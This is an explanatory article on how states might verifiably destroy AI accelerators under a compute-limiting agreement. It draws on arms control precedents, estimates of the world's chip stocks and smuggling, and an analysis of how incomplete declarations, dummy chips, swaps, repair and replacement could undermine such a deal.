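# Verifiable Destruction of AI Accelerators and Its Precedents in Arms Control

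## AI accelerators and how states check each other's disarmament

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Verifiable destruction of accelerators is a proposal under which states that have agreed to hold less computing power would each destroy some of their chips in a way that lets the others verify that they are gone. No state is publicly known to have done this under an international agreement. But states have spent decades destroying tanks, missiles and nerve agent in front of foreign inspectors, and most of what can be said about verifiably destroying chips is based on that experience and on how the hardware is put together.

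### Inside an accelerator

The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, named for the graphics chips they descend from), Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium series. Nvidia's B300, from the company's Blackwell generation, serves as an example here.

The B300 has two dies at its centre, each a piece of silicon that carries circuits. They sit edge to edge, wired together so tightly that programmers can treat them as one processor. Together they hold 208 billion transistors. The dies do the computing, which for an AI model consists almost entirely of multiplying large grids of numbers.

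Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the dies. Each stack is a pile of thin memory chips, placed within millimetres of the processor because the arithmetic units sit idle whenever data arrives late. The B300's stacks hold 288 gigabytes in all, mostly the numbers that make up the model and the intermediate results of its calculations. HBM does essentially none of the arithmetic, but a die without it is close to useless for large models. It is also the most expensive component, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most HBM. They ship it to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that fabricates nearly all leading accelerators, which joins the memory and dies on a common base to form the package, a flat object that fits in one hand.

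Everything outside the package supports it. A board carries the package and regulates its power, which for a B300 can reach 1,400 watts. A server holds several packages along with ordinary processors that feed them work. Nvidia's current rack design is a cabinet about the height of a wardrobe, with 18 server trays that hold four packages each. Together, the 72 packages can draw about 100 kilowatts. The rack also holds 36 ordinary processors and the switches that let the packages exchange data.

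Anyone who wants to destroy only computing power needs to know which parts belong to the accelerator. In its accounts of what chips cost to produce, Epoch AI counts the die, packaging, HBM, base and board as part of the accelerator. It excludes switches, host processors, storage, cooling, power delivery and the building. A state could destroy every accelerator in a data center and keep the rest of the facility ready for new ones.

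### How many there are, and who has them

Accelerators differ so much in power that the number of chips is a poor measure of total computing capacity. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second (arithmetic on low-precision numbers) by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

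By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that chips take about three months to go from sale to operation, so perhaps 16 million of these were running. The number of physical chips shipped by then also happened to be roughly 20 million. These estimates are based on company accounts and analysts' reports, and most could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way.

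Total AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The Russian press report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) dates this to the year ending in the second quarter of 2026. If capacity kept growing at that pace after the end of 2025, cumulative sales would be somewhat above 30 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026, though this is an extrapolation, not a published count. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that new capacity sold per quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. That is slower than in 2023, when it grew roughly sixfold a year as Nvidia's H100 met the first rush of demand after ChatGPT.

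If capacity multiplies by 2.6 in a year, accelerators more than a year old provide less than 40% of the total. An owner growing at the average rate could scrap every accelerator it held twelve months ago and keep over 60% of its computing power. A promise to retire a given number of chips therefore means very little unless it specifies which ones.

The choice of unit has a similar effect. Li's title refers to a second measure, the capacity to serve AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks in many steps), which grew 4.6-fold in the year that peak arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. This capacity also depends on the size and speed of a chip's memory, the speed of its links to other chips and its support for low-precision numbers. In Epoch AI's model, a GB300 (the B300 as sold for Nvidia's racks) can serve eight times as many agent requests as an H200 from the previous generation, though its lead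 in peak 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller. The model is theoretical, and in a check with one real AI system the GB300 reached about half of the predicted throughput. Still, two parties that agreed on equal cuts in H100-equivalents could end up with quite unequal cuts in what their chips can do.

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total, mostly in its own TPUs. Chinese companies held just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but that figure excludes chips smuggled past US export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a later estimate of between 290,000 and 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025. The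 median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

Where AI chips are, who owns them and who uses them are separate questions. Customs records suggest that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, rent nearly all of their computing power from cloud companies.

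Private ownership of accelerators complicates an agreement between governments to retire them. The tanks and missiles that states destroyed in earlier decades belonged to their own armed forces. Most of the accelerators that a US government promised to retire would belong to others, with some leased to third parties and some pledged as security for loans.

### What normally happens to old accelerators

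AI accelerators tend to become outdated before they fail. For Nvidia designs from the V100 onward, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) trained on it. The hardware often remains useful after that. Epoch AI estimates a typical lifespan of three to six years, though people in the industry dispute that range. Many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

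An operator with ageing accelerators usually first moves them to less demanding work, such as running finished models for customers, while newer chips take over training. Later it may sell them to a smaller cloud company or a university, often through a broker who tests and refurbishes used servers. Equipment that nobody will buy goes to a recycler, who removes the parts worth reselling, shreds the boards and sends the fragments to a smelter to recover the copper and gold.

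None of this produces much evidence for an outsider. A recycler may give the owner a certificate of destruction, but owners ask for these mainly to prove that data is gone. Storage drives matter most for that purpose, because an accelerator's HBM loses its contents when the power goes off. Companies therefore routinely destroy drives but have much less reason to destroy accelerators, which sell for more intact.

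### Why a pause or a cap leads to the question of destruction

If several states agree to pause the training of more powerful models, or to cap the computing power that each may run, the cheapest way to comply is to switch some accelerators off. But an accelerator that has been off for a year computes just as fast when switched back on, so a state that changed its mind could undo the whole reduction at little expense. Restarting chips that are still in their racks might take hours or days. Chips in a warehouse would take longer, but new hardware takes only weeks or months to get from delivery to operation, and stored hardware should be no slower.

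Arms controllers call a sudden exit of this kind "breakout", and they judge a limit partly by how much warning it gives the other side. Destroying a chip lengthens the warning, because its owner must then replace it through TSMC and the memory makers, which already can't meet demand. A cap also makes old chips matter more. Today a five-year-old accelerator adds very little to total computing power compared with the new ones arriving every quarter. If nobody may add new ones, it keeps its share of the total for as long as it works.

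Destroying an AI chip, unlike destroying a missile, wastes a civilian asset. An H100 cost about $34,000 at its release, and the same chip that trains a dangerous model can also run a translation service. Sealed storage might cost less and still give enough warning if a state tried to reuse the chips. Destroying chips also does not weaken models proportionally, because a developer that lost half its chips could make up part of the loss by training for longer. Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training computation to more chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer training runs.

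These objections do not change the fact that a state can reverse a shutdown whenever it likes but cannot reverse the destruction of a chip. Whether destroying chips is worthwhile depends heavily on whether the other parties can check that it happened.

### The basic tools of verification

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are doing what they promised. It normally begins with a declaration, a formal statement by each party of what it holds and where. Inspectors can then test this statement. If a party declares 400 tanks at a base and inspectors count 430, everyone can see the discrepancy. But a declaration cannot by itself reveal tanks at an undeclared base. Such undeclared stock, whether hidden or forgotten, is a long-standing concern in the field.

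During on-site inspections, foreign or international officials visit the declared sites. They count, measure and photograph within limits the parties have negotiated, since the host usually has secrets in the same building. Some inspections are scheduled, while others come at short notice to make it harder for the host to remove items before inspectors arrive.

States also monitor each other from outside with satellites, radars and listening posts, which diplomats call "national technical means". In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's. Satellites suited that period's agreements because missile silos are large and fixed. They are less well suited to accelerators, because a satellite can photograph a big data center with its cooling plant and electrical substation, but it cannot count the accelerators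 inside or find a crate of them in a warehouse.

When inspectors return to an item they have counted, they need to know that it is still the same one. A tamper-indicating seal is a closure that nobody can open and restore without leaving traces. Like the seal on a medicine bottle, it does not keep anyone out. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency put these seals on containers of nuclear material and often monitor the containers with cameras as well. A chain of custody is an unbroken record of where an item was and who held it, backed by seals and cameras.

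The most intrusive tool is permanent monitoring, in which inspectors or their instruments stay on the site. In one form, portal monitoring, inspectors at a factory's gates examine anything leaving that is big enough to contain a forbidden item, so they can tell whether the factory has resumed making such items.

Elimination is the removal of an item from a treaty's count by an agreed procedure, usually destruction. A witnessed elimination is one that inspectors from another party or an international body watch. Most experience with witnessed elimination on a large scale comes from three agreements.

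Twenty-two members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in November 1990. The treaty led them to destroy or convert more than 50,000 tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. By mid-1991 they had eliminated all 2,692 of their declared ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

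The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and now has 193 parties. The states that had declared chemical weapons stockpiles finished destroying them in July 2023. In total, they destroyed a little over 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

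## What a claim of verified destruction asserts

The proposals to verifiably destroy AI chips, as states did with tanks and nerve agent, come from researchers, and some are only a few sentences long. They also differ in the purpose of the destruction, which affects what a party would have to prove.

### The proposals

The simplest proposal comes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Under it, the United States and China would each destroy a fraction of their chips when AI reached an agreed level of capability. Greenblatt was answering the common objection that nobody could enforce a deal between the two countries to slow AI down. He replied that checking what a chip computes is hard, but checking that it has been destroyed is easy. He thought such a deal was probably worse than a well-run comprehensive agreement, which could leave chips in place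 for safety research or ordinary business. He also granted that each country would need a good idea of how many chips the other's developers control, which he called doable but not trivial. One commenter on his post estimated that intelligence agencies could get within 5% of the true number, but someone replied that two public estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production differ by 50%. Greenblatt also refers readers to "Cull the GPUs", a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

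The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, has produced a much fuller text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban the largest training runs and bring nearly all AI chips into declared sites, where inspectors could check how they are used. Under Article V, broken, defective and surplus chips still count as working ones until the treaty's technical body has arranged to certify their destruction. Parties may not destroy chips without oversight, or salvage or resell the parts without permission.

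The draft treaty forbids a state to destroy its own chips. Without that rule, a state could explain any missing crate by claiming it had scrapped the chips. The draft leaves the details of the destruction procedure and its certificate to a future annex, so it establishes when a chip stops being counted but not how anyone would know that the chip is beyond use.

In their notes, Scher and colleagues call gathering chips in monitored sites the only feasible option at present, short of physically destroying every existing stockpile. Another version of the notes is on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. That version states that gathering the chips would make them easier to destroy if a party kept violating the treaty, while the paper uses "disable" instead of "destroy". Destroying chips in response to violations would be enforcement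 against an unwilling state rather than a reduction that both sides have agreed to carry out.

In an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker imagines a rule that would allow high-end AI chips only in factories, data centers, storage sites and "elimination facilities", or in transit between them for a limited time. He worries that the operator of an elimination facility could report melting chips that it had in fact sent elsewhere. To guard against this, he suggests that inspectors attend a specified procedure and that unattended surveillance equipment also record it.

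Baker's alternative is to require a period of storage before elimination, so that the chips are obsolete or unusable by the time anyone could steal them. This works only while the rest of the world keeps buying faster chips, which a cap might stop. Baker calls the whole scheme "not a policy suggestion". He wrote it to show that states could check chip accounts mainly with methods that have succeeded in nuclear arms control.

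The AI researcher David Krueger goes furthest. His April 2026 post, *Systematically Dismantle the AI Compute Supply Chain*, calls for an international commitment to get rid of both advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people who hand in unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. Countries would need ways to check on each other, but Krueger does not describe them. He argues that delay makes the plan harder because chips and the knowledge of how to make them spread, and a late effort is "bound to miss something".

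### What governments are discussing

All of these proposals come from outside government, and the official talks between the United States and China concern much more modest steps. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings notes in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks* that even this was not a formal agreement. In the dialogue Brookings describes, which "is not a negotiation at all", each side would explain how it identifies and reduces particular risks, which might lead to mutual understandings.

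An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai takes a similar view of the talks that Xi and Donald Trump held in Beijing. It describes their value as sustained dialogue, predicts no immediate breakthrough, and discusses advanced chips as a question of export controls. Before the two countries' AI dialogue of September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged them to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development, but warned against expecting a treaty. On 25 September Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Both are ways of exchanging information, and neither by itself limits how many chips a country may hold or requires it to destroy any.

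### Five premises

Suppose a state declares 500,000 accelerators, all of one model, and promises to destroy 200,000. Inspectors watch 200,000 go through a shredder. The other party would now like to conclude that the state has given up 200,000 working chips and that it has 300,000 left. For that, five things have to be true:

1. The declaration listed every chip the state held.
2. The chips it presented were real and working.
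3. The chips that inspectors examined were the same ones that reached the shredder.
4. Nobody can restore what came out.
5. The state did not replace what it lost.

Any of these can fail while the other four hold.

**The declaration is incomplete.** The state holds 700,000 chips but declares only 500,000. It then destroys 200,000 of the declared chips, following every procedure correctly. It still has 500,000 chips, the number it declared at the start, so the promised cut of 40% is really a cut of 29%. More careful monitoring of the destruction could not have revealed this, because the undeclared chips were never going to be sent to the shredder.

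**Scrap and dummies.** This time the state lists all 500,000 of its chips, but 200,000 have already burnt out in service, and it sends those to be destroyed. It has 300,000 working chips left, as promised, but it had the same number before, so it has given up nothing while its rival shredded working hardware. Empty packages with convincing labels would work as well as burnt-out chips, provided that the state had listed them.

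MIRI's treaty counts broken chips as working. The rule does little harm there, because its purpose is to keep track of hardware and a party earns no credit for each chip it destroys. In Greenblatt's deal, where each side must destroy a fraction of its chips, the same rule would let both sides meet their obligations with chips that were already broken. Krueger's buybacks have the same weakness, since people will bring broken chips to a buyer who pays well and doesn't test them.

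Suppose inspectors test the 200,000 chips at a warehouse and find that they all work. During the two-day truck journey to the shredder, the state swaps 150,000 of them for dead chips of the same model with copied serial numbers. The count at the shredder is right and the labels match the list, but the state still has 150,000 working chips that the other party believes were destroyed.

**Damage that someone can repair.** Suppose the parties agree that cutting through the circuit board is enough. Inspectors confirm the type and number of chips and watch a saw cut through every board. The saw misses the packages, which contain the dies and the memory, and a workshop later removes them and solders them to new boards. The inspectors' report was accurate, but the agreed procedure was inadequate.

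A state could destroy 200,000 working chips beyond repair and replace them with 200,000 more in the following months. If the old chips were H100s, about 87,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips would restore the same peak arithmetic, since each is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s. The state's companies could also rent chips in a country outside the agreement, so the national inventory would stay down while the computing continued abroad.

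At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Li measured, new deliveries would make up for the destruction of half the world's chips in about five months.

The five cases differ in which conclusion they spoil, and a little bookkeeping makes this clear:

Net working chips given up = destroyed − (scrap + swapped + restored + replaced)

Working chips left = declared − destroyed + (undeclared + swapped + restored + replaced)

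"Destroyed" here means the number of chips that inspectors recorded at the shredder. Undeclared chips affect only the number left, and scrap affects only the number given up. Some scrap is therefore acceptable under a treaty that sets a ceiling, but not under a deal meant to require the same sacrifice from each side. Greenblatt's deal is closer to the second kind.

The errors also add up. Suppose the state in the example gained 20,000 chips, or 4% of its declared stock, from each of the four items in the second bracket. It would end with 380,000 chips, about 27% more than the 300,000 it should have, even though no single check missed much. Baker makes the same point about chip accounts in general, that the margin allowed in each part of the problem has to be smaller than the margin the parties can accept overall.

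### Is destruction easier to verify than limits on use?

Greenblatt's comparison is strongest on what happens after destruction. A working chip can be used to train a forbidden model at any time, so a limit on use needs checking for as long as the chip lasts, while a chip that nobody can restore needs checking only once.

That difference matters if relations break down. As Baker recounts, the United States and Russia suspended inspections under New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Russia later suspended its participation altogether during its invasion of Ukraine. If a similar break interrupted a limit on chip use, every chip under the limit would be available for forbidden work, but a country could not recover chips it had already destroyed.

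Verifying destruction also requires inspectors to learn much less than monitoring how chips are used. At a shredder, they need to know what model of chip they are looking at and whether it works, but not what it has been computing. Monitoring use is harder because nobody can tell from the outside of a server whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, Scher and colleagues would combine inspectors and tamper-proof cameras with measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and the technical body could rerun some of that work to see whether the results matched. This brings foreign inspectors close to trade secrets and customers' data. Mechanisms built into the chips might eventually make monitoring less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues, relying on an earlier estimate, expect robust versions to take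 two to five more years to develop. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, their draft requires operators to switch the chips off and inspectors to keep verifying that they stay off.

Custody is also easier, or at least needed for less time. The custody record must be unbroken from the examination to the shredder, which might take days, whereas a limit on use requires someone to know where every chip is for years.

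Choussat and Khoja (2026), however, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that verifying use needs no new technology, only inspectors inside the companies. American and Chinese inspectors would work on site with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing. Most AI companies already record much of this for their own purposes. Choussat and Khoja also argue that inspectors would add little risk to company secrets, because governments can steal them anyway.

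This weakens Greenblatt's case, since it means that a state with enough political will could restrict use soon without scrapping anything. But Choussat and Khoja's case rests on argument, and its hardest assumption to defend is that the inspectors see complete records. A company that hides a training run from its shareholders risks a lawsuit, but if its government ordered it to hide one from foreign inspectors, the government would help. Choussat and Khoja also want far more access than inspectors would need to verify shredding, and a state might well refuse it.

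A more technical answer is the "Glass Perimeter", which *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify* presents as a reworking of a draft proposal by Naci Cankaya. A glass light splitter would copy all the data leaving a data center to the verifying state's computer on the site, which would reduce each output to a short digital fingerprint and send out only that. The verifier could then pick outputs at random and have the calculation behind each one repeated in a sealed room, to check that it was permitted and that the fingerprint matched.

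If a share *p* of all outputs broke the rules, the chance that *n* random checks would all come up clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. After 300 clean checks, the verifier can therefore be 95% confident that less than 1% of outputs broke the rules, however large the data center. The scheme is still at an early stage. It suits finished models better than training, where thousands of chips exchange data continuously and there may be no separate output to check for long stretches.

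The same arithmetic helps with destruction. If inspectors test 300 chips chosen at random from the 200,000 at the warehouse and all of them work, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 2,000 of the lot are dead. They need this test because a party that gets credit for every chip it destroys has a strong incentive to pass off dead chips as live ones. Limits on use don't create that incentive, because a dead chip in a monitored data center cannot break them.

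Confirming that a declaration is complete is about as hard in either case. Random checks on data traffic cover only the buildings a state has declared, just as a shredder destroys only the chips the state brings. Choussat and Khoja would address hidden projects by auditing chip suppliers' production and sales records and comparing the totals with each side's declaration. Someone verifying destruction would want the same records.

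Nuclear inspections give reason for caution here. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems, but an earlier system that focused on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. International inspectors investigated what turned out to be secret facilities in four states, and in three of those states they did so mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. Closer monitoring of declared material would not have replaced those tips.

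Replacement may be harder to police under a destruction deal than under a limit on use. If a state accepts inspectors wherever it runs AI chips, a newly bought chip comes under the same rule as the old ones as soon as it is installed. A deal to destroy a fraction of each side's chips does not cover new chips in this way, because it does not restrict how the remaining chips are used. To make the reduction last, the parties would also have to limit new supply. This could involve monitoring from the fabrication of the dies and memory through to installation, with a possible ceiling on yearly production, as in MIRI's draft, or closing the factories, as Krueger proposes.

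The chips that remain also make it easier to hide others. Baker worries about chips "hidden in plain sight" in declared server rooms, and suggests that inspectors count the chips there and check the identifiers of some of them. If no inspections followed a one-off reduction, a state could put an undeclared or newly bought accelerator in an ordinary rack beside permitted ones of the same model, without having to build a secret data center that satellites might spot.

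So a deal that began with destroying chips would soon need inspectors in data centers and some control over chip factories, which is a good part of what a limit on use requires. The advantage Greenblatt describes still holds, but it is narrower. Inspectors can count chips without seeing the logs, the code or the customers' data, and a state that would never show those to a rival might still allow the count.

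## Counting the chips: declarations and hidden stock

An incomplete declaration does more or less damage depending on how deeply the parties have agreed to cut their stocks, so a count that is good enough for one deal can be nearly useless for another.

### How a small undercount grows

Suppose a state hides a share *h* of its chips and destroys a fraction *d* of the ones it declares. It keeps all the hidden chips, plus whatever part of the declared stock it did not have to destroy:

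Share of the original stock that remains = *h* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *h*)

If the declaration were complete, 1 − *d* would remain. Multiplying out the brackets gives 1 − *d* + *dh*, so the excess is *dh*, or *dh*/(1 − *d*) as a proportion of what should remain.

If a state hides 5% of its chips and destroys half of the rest, it keeps 52.5% instead of 50%, which is 5% more than intended. Most negotiators could probably accept that. If it destroys 90% of the rest, it keeps 14.5% instead of 10%, which is 45% more. The hidden stock is the same size in both cases, but it is larger relative to what the state is allowed to keep.

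| Cut in declared stock | Should remain | Remains with 5% hidden | Excess over target | Largest hidden share that keeps the excess within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 81% | 1.25% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 45% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 5.95% | 495% | 0.1% |

One reply to Greenblatt's proposal makes the same point with a slightly different calculation. In its example, a 90% cut misses 5% of the chips, so 10% plus 5% remain, which is 50% more than intended. This adds the hidden chips to the counted stock. If a state has 100 counted chips and 5 uncounted ones, destroying 90 leaves 15 where the other side expected 10. The formula above treats the 5% as a share of all the state's chips, so only 95 of its 100 chips are counted, and 9.5 of those survive alongside the 5 hidden ones, for a total of 14.5. The two results differ little, and under either method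 deeper cuts require more accurate counts.

The commenter who expected intelligence agencies to get within 5% thought that enough for a "minimal version" of the deal. The table is roughly consistent with this for a cut of half. But a state could hide more than 5% of its chips even if estimates were that accurate. Suppose a state has a million chips and its rival's estimate is 5% low, at 950,000. If the rival accepts any declaration within 5% of its estimate, the state can declare 902,500 and hide nearly 10%. After a 90% cut it would have about 188,000 chips instead of 100,000. The state would be taking a risk, since agencies don't publish their estimates. An estimate that was 5% high would make an honest state look as if it were cheating.

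A cheat would also choose carefully which chips to hide. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives figures that imply a B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. A state that owned 95 H100s for every 5 B300s and hid only the B300s would hide 5% of its chips but nearly 11% of its computing power. The formula works for either chips or computing power, but the parties need to apply it to whichever they care about.

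The same percentage margin also covers far more chips in the United States than in China, the two largest holders. If the United States has about 72% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, 5% of its stock is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than a third of China's likely total. Beijing would therefore have good reason to want a tighter margin on the American count than Washington needs on the Chinese one.

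### What outsiders can count today

Researchers outside the industry mostly estimate the number of chips from revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter for AI computing, divides it among chip models using executives' remarks to investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. The price estimate is a weak point. For H100s and H200s sold in 2024, Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000, and the lowest price gives a count 28% higher than the highest.

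Epoch AI's model can be checked against figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed in late 2025. They amount to 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells shipped through October, excluding China. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is only about 2% low because the errors largely cancel, but it underestimates computing power by about 7% because Blackwells are much faster. Huang's own figure for Blackwell was 6 million, since he counted dies, and each package has two. An honest declaration could therefore be wrong by a factor of two if it didn't specify the unit.

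This is about as good as public counting gets, since Nvidia discloses more about its volumes than most of its competitors do. Even so, according to its *Changelog* (2026), Epoch AI found in April 2026 that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a catch-all category of other owners, which inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. This unintentional error was as large as the entire margin that optimists hope for.

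Sales also differ somewhat from stock. Chip companies book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, who may be a server assembler, and Epoch AI leaves unsold inventory out of its headline figures. Cambricon, a Chinese designer that publishes unit numbers, made 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 and sold 117,436. A count based on that year's sales would miss about 10,000 chips, or about 8% of production.

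Epoch AI has to rely on other analysts' figures for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, and those for 2025 vary widely. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, projected 805,000 Ascend accelerators, including 653,000 of the newer 910C model. The brokerage Bernstein expected 700,000, half of them 910Cs. The market research firm IDC later put Huawei's shipments at about 812,000, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. But a US official told Congress that Huawei's capacity for the year was "at or below 200,000", according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Epoch AI suspects that this figure covers only chips made entirely within China, without imported dies or memory.

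The gap between Bloomberg's and SemiAnalysis's figures depends heavily on whether chips or dies are counted. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei to Double Output of AI Chip as Nvidia Wavers in China* (2025) implies about 300,000 910Cs for 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis's number. The same reporting, relayed in Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year*, put Huawei's output at up to a million Ascend dies. A 910C contains two dies and the older 910B one, so SemiAnalysis's projection equals about 1.46 million dies, 46% above Bloomberg's maximum. This is probably close to the comparison behind the 50% difference described in the reply to Greenblatt.

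A declaration that listed only finished chips would leave out any remaining stock of loose dies. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis believes Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made at TSMC and lacks the high-bandwidth memory to turn them all into accelerators. Huawei has been using up this stockpile.

The parties would also have to agree on what counts as an accelerator. IDC counted about 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025, while IFP estimates that in the same year Nvidia produced only 460,000 H20s, the cut-down model it designed for the Chinese market. Smuggling could explain part of the gap, but more of it probably comes from cheaper cards that IDC counts and IFP does not.

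### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in China blends two separate calculations set out in its *Diversion and resale* (2026). One adds up the cases in indictments and press investigations, then scales up the total to account for undetected smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one probably moves, which gives about 700,000.

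The known smuggling cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for about 90% of that. In the larger, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, of which Nvidia could find about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed may have an innocent explanation. But because two cases make up nearly all of the known total, one more large, undetected case would make the true total much higher. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found between 10% and 80% of the smuggling. Its middle guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

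More recent evidence supports large-scale smuggling but does not establish how many chips were smuggled. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. At Kuala Lumpur airport, Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 AI servers falsely described as computer components, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments worth a total of $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, but warned that its findings "almost certainly understate" the real volume.

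Epoch AI's ratios imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through legal imports and domestic production. Adding the low and high estimates of smuggling brings the total to between 1.5 and 2.8 million, which is 20% below to 50% above the middle value. This range does not account for the disagreement about Huawei. If China declared only the chips it had made or legally imported, the hidden share *h* would be about 35% under the median smuggling estimate. After destroying half of the declared chips, China would still have 68% of its computing power.

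The government might make such a declaration without intending to deceive. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so Beijing has had little reason to track them, and buyers have reason to keep quiet about suppliers who face prison elsewhere. A truthful list would expose those suppliers, so Washington might have to promise not to use it as evidence for prosecutions, which would be awkward for an administration to defend at home.

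It is unclear whether intelligence agencies could do much better than this, though they can intercept messages, recruit insiders and demand records from companies at home. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses hope that the US government secretly has a credible estimate, but calls for new reporting rules in case it doesn't. The 5% forecast also rests on the assumption that nobody will seriously try to hide chips until late in the process, so ordinary business records will exist. That seems reasonable for most of the American stock, although Beijing might not believe American manufacturers' records. It is already false for smuggled chips, which their sellers have been hiding since the export controls began.

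### Syria, Iraq and South Africa

Even well-executed destruction helps little when the declaration is incomplete, as Syria shows. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes after a nerve-agent attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus. It declared weapons at 26 locations, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, oversaw the destruction of the declared stock. Syria then amended its declaration repeatedly as inspectors questioned it, and from 2014 onwards the OPCW could never confirm that the declaration was complete.

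In May 2026, about 17 months after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad, inspectors found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at several undeclared sites in Syria. The OPCW has reason to believe there are another 100 sites, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). UN News' *Syria* describes some of the rockets as the type used at Ghouta. These weapons were presumably still hidden in July 2023, when the world's declared stockpiles reached zero.

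The inspectors had known for years that Syria's figures were inconsistent, but they couldn't find what was missing until a new government chose to help, arranging 32 visits and handing over more than 60,000 pages of documents. France told the Security Council that the find was only beginning to reveal the extent of the hidden programme, while Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW had assigned blame. The weapons then had to be declared and destroyed through the ordinary process. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), an article for Syria's state news agency, described that work as under way in September. The same agency reported that the OPCW's director-general praised Syria's cooperation in November.

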